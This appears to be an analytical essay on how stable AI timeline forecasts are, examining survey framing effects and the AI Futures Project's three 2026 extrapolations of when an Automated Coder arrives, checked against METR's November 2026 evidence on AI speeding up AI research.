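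The AI Digest's survey provides a more direct test. If skill at short-term forecasting carried over to HLMI, we might expect people with more accurate HLMI dates to make more accurate benchmark forecasts. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores, but Epoch AI found that they were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suggests that the groups were similarly accurate because some people expect HLMI to take decades on the grounds that benchmarks leave out much of what work requires, a view compatible with fast progress on every benchmark.

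This disagreement can shift an AGI forecast by ten years, as LEAP's spring 2026 results show. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute). Suppose AI reaches the software milestone in 2028, after two years instead of four. If the remaining 20 years stay the same, AGI moves to 2048. If the expert overestimated the whole wait by the same factor, it halves from 24 years to 12, and AGI moves to 2038. Both cases have the same early milestone, so we can't use it to tell which correction is right.

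### A claim coarse enough to survive every wording

One could argue that even if the survey can't support a particular date, it still supports a vaguer claim, such as a substantial chance of full automation within decades. Shifts of decades in the answers weaken that claim less than they weaken a specific date. Whether the survey supports it depends on what probability counts as "substantial" and how many decades are allowed. The table gives the median chances implied by the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated.

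| Question | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked for years | 50% | 90% |
| HLMI, asked for probabilities | 30% | At least 50% |
| FAOL, asked for years | Below 10% | Between 10% and 50% |
| FAOL, asked for probabilities | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts from all four versions give at least a 10% chance within 50 years. Both FAOL versions give a chance of 50% or less within 50 years and less than 10% within 20 years. The claim that AI researchers see a substantial chance of full automation within the next two decades therefore relies on the HLMI question.

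The average answers are somewhat higher than the medians because a minority gave high probabilities. People asked for the probability of FAOL gave an average of 12% within 20 years and 25% within 50, but at least 15% of them gave it no chance within 50 years. The coarse claim is therefore true of the typical respondent, but it is not a consensus.

A 10% chance within 50 years would matter a lot to a government or a pension fund. But people may choose a round number like 10% to mean that they can't rule something out, much as many respondents seem to use 5% for extinction. The answers would fit almost as well if the typical respondent meant 5% or 15%. The claim that holds under every wording is thus much weaker than a median date of 2047, and a reader could accept it without changing many plans that depend on the next 20 years.

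### Whether other methods are as unstable

The stronger conclusion, that agreement between any forecasting methods is weak evidence, depends on the fifth premise. Critics who compare wording tests to drug trials rightly argue that the answers to one question can't show whether another wording would have changed them, just as the results of treated patients alone can't show whether a drug works. ESPAI looks unstable partly because its team tested different wordings. Most prediction platforms and expert panels have published only one version of each question, so we don't know how stable their answers are. This is a good reason to withhold judgment about the fifth premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

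Some methods, such as projections of computing costs, have no survey respondents whom wording could influence. But a projection still requires choices that resemble wording, such as how much computation to treat as enough. For instance, Hadshar's use of superforecasters' estimates in the biological anchors model roughly doubled the model's forecast wait. That effect is about as large as the effect of question format in ESPAI and, as a ratio, about half as large as the effect of asking about occupations.

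Extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete are less sensitive to how full automation is defined, at least when measured in years. If full automation requires tasks of 4,000 hours (about two years of human work) rather than forty, the extrapolation adds fewer than seven doublings, which take about four years at the seven-month rate. This hundredfold difference in the threshold moves the date by much less than the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. However, it more than doubles the wait, from three years to about seven. The calculation also assumes that task length is the right measure, and an error in that assumption could move the date far more.

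It is harder to tell whether personal forecasts are independent of the surveys. Karnofsky, for instance, cited the 2016 survey's HLMI date alongside his other evidence when he gave his own estimate of 2060. To the extent that forecasters rely on the survey, its instability carries over to their dates, and their agreement with it partly reflects that reliance.

So the fifth premise is partly true. Changes by a factor of two seem common across methods, but nobody has shown that most methods change by a factor of four when someone rewords the question. Even if most did, the stronger conclusion would not necessarily follow, because independent errors tend to cancel. If four independent methods were each typically wrong by a factor of two, their average would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

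Instability does more damage when analysts are free to choose which version of each method to use. Suppose two methods are pure guesswork, and each is equally likely to land in any of five date ranges. If each method has one version, they will agree one time in five. If each has two versions that land in different ranges, and an analyst may pick either version of each, at least one pair will match seven times in ten. If the analyst commits to one version of each method before seeing any dates, the chance of an accidental match stays at one in five, however unstable the methods are.

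## Three extrapolations from 2026 that gave similar dates

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, used three methods to forecast the date of the same event and were surprised by how close the results were. Most of their inputs are public, so we can check how much the dates depend on them. Important new evidence appeared less than three months later, so this is a rare chance to see how such an agreement held up.

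### One milestone and three ways to date it

The forecasts are for the arrival of an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is far narrower than HLMI or LEAP's AGI, since it concerns one kind of work at one company. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

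All three methods are parts of one model, and each estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The rest of the model, which all three share, converts that estimate into a date by projecting growth in computing power, research staff and AI's help with AI research.

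**Task length.** The original method extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, until they reach a length the forecaster considers sufficient. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether the required length was one month or 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart, which is nearly three and a half years of progress at one doubling every four months. He later cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

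**Speed-up.** Another method, the authors' favorite, estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, then extends that trend to the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide.

**Revenue.** The last method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score based on many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The method then uses a guess of how much revenue the developer would have when an Automated Coder arrives.

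They also had to choose a growth rate for revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold. Another tenfold increase would take a year at Anthropic's past rate, 14 to 17 months at the assumed five- to sevenfold rate, and 20 to 25 months at OpenAI's rate.

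The choice of endpoint affects the date even more. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the combined revenue of frontier AI companies from $20 billion a year, at 4.1-fold annual growth, to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy. This put AGI at the end of 2031. With an endpoint of $1 trillion, the same calculation would give autumn 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason to be more confident in the forecast. The authors together called it a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, but stressed that they were still very uncertain.

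### The speed-up calculation

The authors published a simple version of the speed-up method. If *u* is the present speed-up, *u* = 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and *u* = 1 means that AI makes no difference. The model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months. The wait until the speed-up reaches *U* is then

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1x must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from mid-August 2026, or May 2028. The table shows the dates that other inputs give from the same starting point.

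| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up required | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
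| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |

The present speed-up matters less than the doubling time, because halving the excess adds only one doubling time to the wait, while a change in the doubling time scales the entire wait. The longest wait in the table is still nearly five times the shortest, a larger ratio than the one between FAOL and HLMI in the 2023 survey. In years, however, the dates here are much closer together, with only three years between the earliest and the latest.

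All of these starting values and both doubling times come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered. The 32x figure is the full model's median speed-up at the milestone. He lowered it to 20x because the full model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. So the endpoint of the simple speed-up method comes partly from the model that all three methods share.

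A reader of the update made a more basic objection, that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the work almost instantly but can't do the remaining 5%. Programmers would be about 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them would finish nothing. The speed-up could therefore follow a smooth trend past 20x without AI becoming an Automated Coder.

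### Staff estimates and measured speed-ups

The 2x is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up in an internal survey in April 2026, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4x. The much lower figures of 1.04x and 1.2x come from an experiment in which METR (2026) paid open-source developers and randomly chose which tasks they did with AI.

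Ten developers who had taken part in an earlier experiment finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI (a speed-up of about 1.2x). The 47 new developers took 4% less time. Both estimates are imprecise. For the returning developers, the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from about 1.6x to 0.9x. The formula gives no date for a speed-up of 1x or less.

METR thinks these results are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

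The experiment also took place in late 2025, well before the forecast. If the speed-up was 1.2x in November 2025 and the excess doubled every five months, it would have reached 1.7x by August 2026. Starting from 1.7x gives a wait of 24 months, only three more than Kokotajlo's. The difference in dates could therefore explain much of the apparent conflict with the 1.2x figure. However, the same adjustment to the 1.04x figure still gives a wait of about 35 months.

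The doubling time also depends on staff answers. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The extrapolation uses 3.5 months instead because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

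Kokotajlo accepts that the staff probably overestimate their speed-up, but argues that a constant bias would not affect the doubling time. This is right if they always overstate the excess over 1x by the same factor, just as a constant effect of question format cancels out when we compare two rounds of ESPAI. But the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later and apparently broader poll. Selecting heavy users probably raised the earlier figure, which would make the growth look too slow. Switching from a median to a geometric mean could bias the growth estimate in either direction.

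Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose intuition was that the trend was slower. The input with the most influence on the date had therefore started as a survey result but came to depend partly on other researchers' judgment.

### What a framing test of the inputs would look like

A survey by METR (2026) comes close to testing for framing effects. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. With the other inputs unchanged, a present speed-up of 3x gives a wait of 16 months, and 1.4x gives 28 months. The second wait is about 1.7 times the first, which is similar to the effect of question format on HLMI dates.

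Part of this difference is real, because speed and value are separate quantities. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand but adds little to the project. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count the time all their AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The choice between speed and value still matters for the forecast, which has to use the same measure for the present speed-up and the 20x threshold.

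Another discrepancy looks more like a framing effect. One question asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. METR expected one answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the two were meaningfully inconsistent.

The same survey suggests slower growth than the authors assumed. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. From 2025 to 2026, the excess over 1x doubled about every seven months, which would lengthen Kokotajlo's 21-month wait to 29 months. From 2026 to 2027, it would double only about every 20 months, and the wait would be more than seven years. The respondents were not staff of the leading AI companies, and their forecast may be no better than a cautious guess,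 but the question had the same wording for all three years.

An AI company could run a proper test by asking a random half of its staff how much faster AI makes them, and the other half how much of last month's work they would have finished without it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) already recommended that the company change the framing of its staff survey, question more people and offer finer answer options.

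The forecasters' own parameters also need a test. Half of a group could give a doubling time, and the other half could give the speed-up they expect in a year. Starting from 2x, a five-month doubling time implies 6.3x after 12 months. A forecaster who finds five months reasonable might well answer 4x when asked about next year, which implies a doubling time of 7.6 months and a wait of 32 months instead of 21. Neither answer would be obviously unreasonable, and the authors could publish both dates.

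### How independent the dates were

The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, but say they did their best not to look at the resulting dates while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, saw results from the simple speed-up model before he set his own speed-up parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters without working out what they implied.

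This guards against trying one value after another until the dates match. It does less to prevent bias from a forecaster's general sense of how close the milestone is. Someone who feels that it is about two years away may find finish lines about two years ahead plausible in all three methods. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It also cites ESPAI's framing effects, including the dates of 2047 and 2116, as a reason for making its own forecast instead of relying on experts.

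Lifland and colleagues' final forecasts for the Automated Coder suggest how much the date depends on who supplies the numbers. The forecasts include each person's adjustments to the model's results.

| Forecaster | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Wait to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 15 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 29 months |
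| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 41 months |

Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, while the dates from three people using the same model differed by up to 26 months, a factor of 2.7. Campbell and Fiske found that ratings of different traits agreed closely when the same classmates supplied them. Kokotajlo's expectations may similarly have influenced all three methods. The comparison is only suggestive, because the table includes adjustments made outside the model.

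The forecasters also disagreed about how much to trust the model. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than its results warranted on their own, because the methods agreed. Halstead thought the model's probability of nearly 90% by January 2035 was too high and lowered it to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

Kokotajlo found further support by comparing real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in April 2025 in which coding is fully automated at the start of 2027. The group estimated that real progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028.

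This method could hardly have given a very different date, because the scenario allowed 21 months for the milestone, and any pace between 50% and 100% of the scenario's gives a date between January 2027 and autumn 2028. The estimated pace depends on how one averages the predictions. For 2025, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found 58% to 66% when averaging over categories, and 75% or 84% when averaging over individual predictions.

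### The evidence that arrived in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

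In the forecasts five days later, all the group's forecasters thought a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

An AI that replaces researchers must also be able to do their coding, so the Automated Coder should arrive no later than that AI. Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder must therefore have moved earlier by at least two years. Kokotajlo's may have moved by only a few months, or not at all.

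The agreement in August could not have revealed this, because all three methods used the same rate of progress, which the new evidence called into question. If all three had placed the Automated Coder 20 points above the current level of the ECI, they would have predicted its arrival in 16 months at the August rate of 15 points a year, and in eight months at twice that rate. They would have agreed perfectly in both cases. Their agreement was evidence about how capable an AI must be to replace programmers, but it was little evidence about how fast AI was approaching that level.

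The part the extrapolations shared had been heavily revised more than once. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, in significant part because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. If METR is right, the lowered estimate was too low.

The size of the November surprise is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks put the acceleration anywhere between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4x acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is only about 1.3x. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which figure is best.

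The new forecasts also use several methods that give fairly similar dates. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's trajectories that matched a 1.7x effect in November, the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, with the latest coming from extending the staff's own estimates of their speed-up. Several methods depend on the same report or on other data from Anthropic, so an error in the estimated acceleration would again affect more than one of them.

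In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports another match, between her estimate that AI has sped up research labor about 10x and the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report. She estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress and has not sped up. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raises this to about 10x because new ideas become harder to find.

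This comparison is more informative than the one between the August methods because one figure starts from the measured performance of AI models and the other from people's impressions of their work. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed importance of labor. If labor counted for a third of the research input instead of half, the square would become a cube, and the range before the final adjustment would be 8x to 27x.

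The staff answers also followed their earlier trend for another seven months. That trend started at 4x in April, with the excess over 1x doubling every 3.5 months, which implied 13x by early November. Kokotajlo had discounted the answers, using a starting speed-up of 2x and a doubling time of five months instead. Taken at face value in August, they would have put the Automated Coder in May 2027, a year earlier than his simple calculation did. The staff may still be overestimating their speed-up by a constant factor.

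Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but did not accept the new dates. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. He also thought many people should have changed their forecasts months before.
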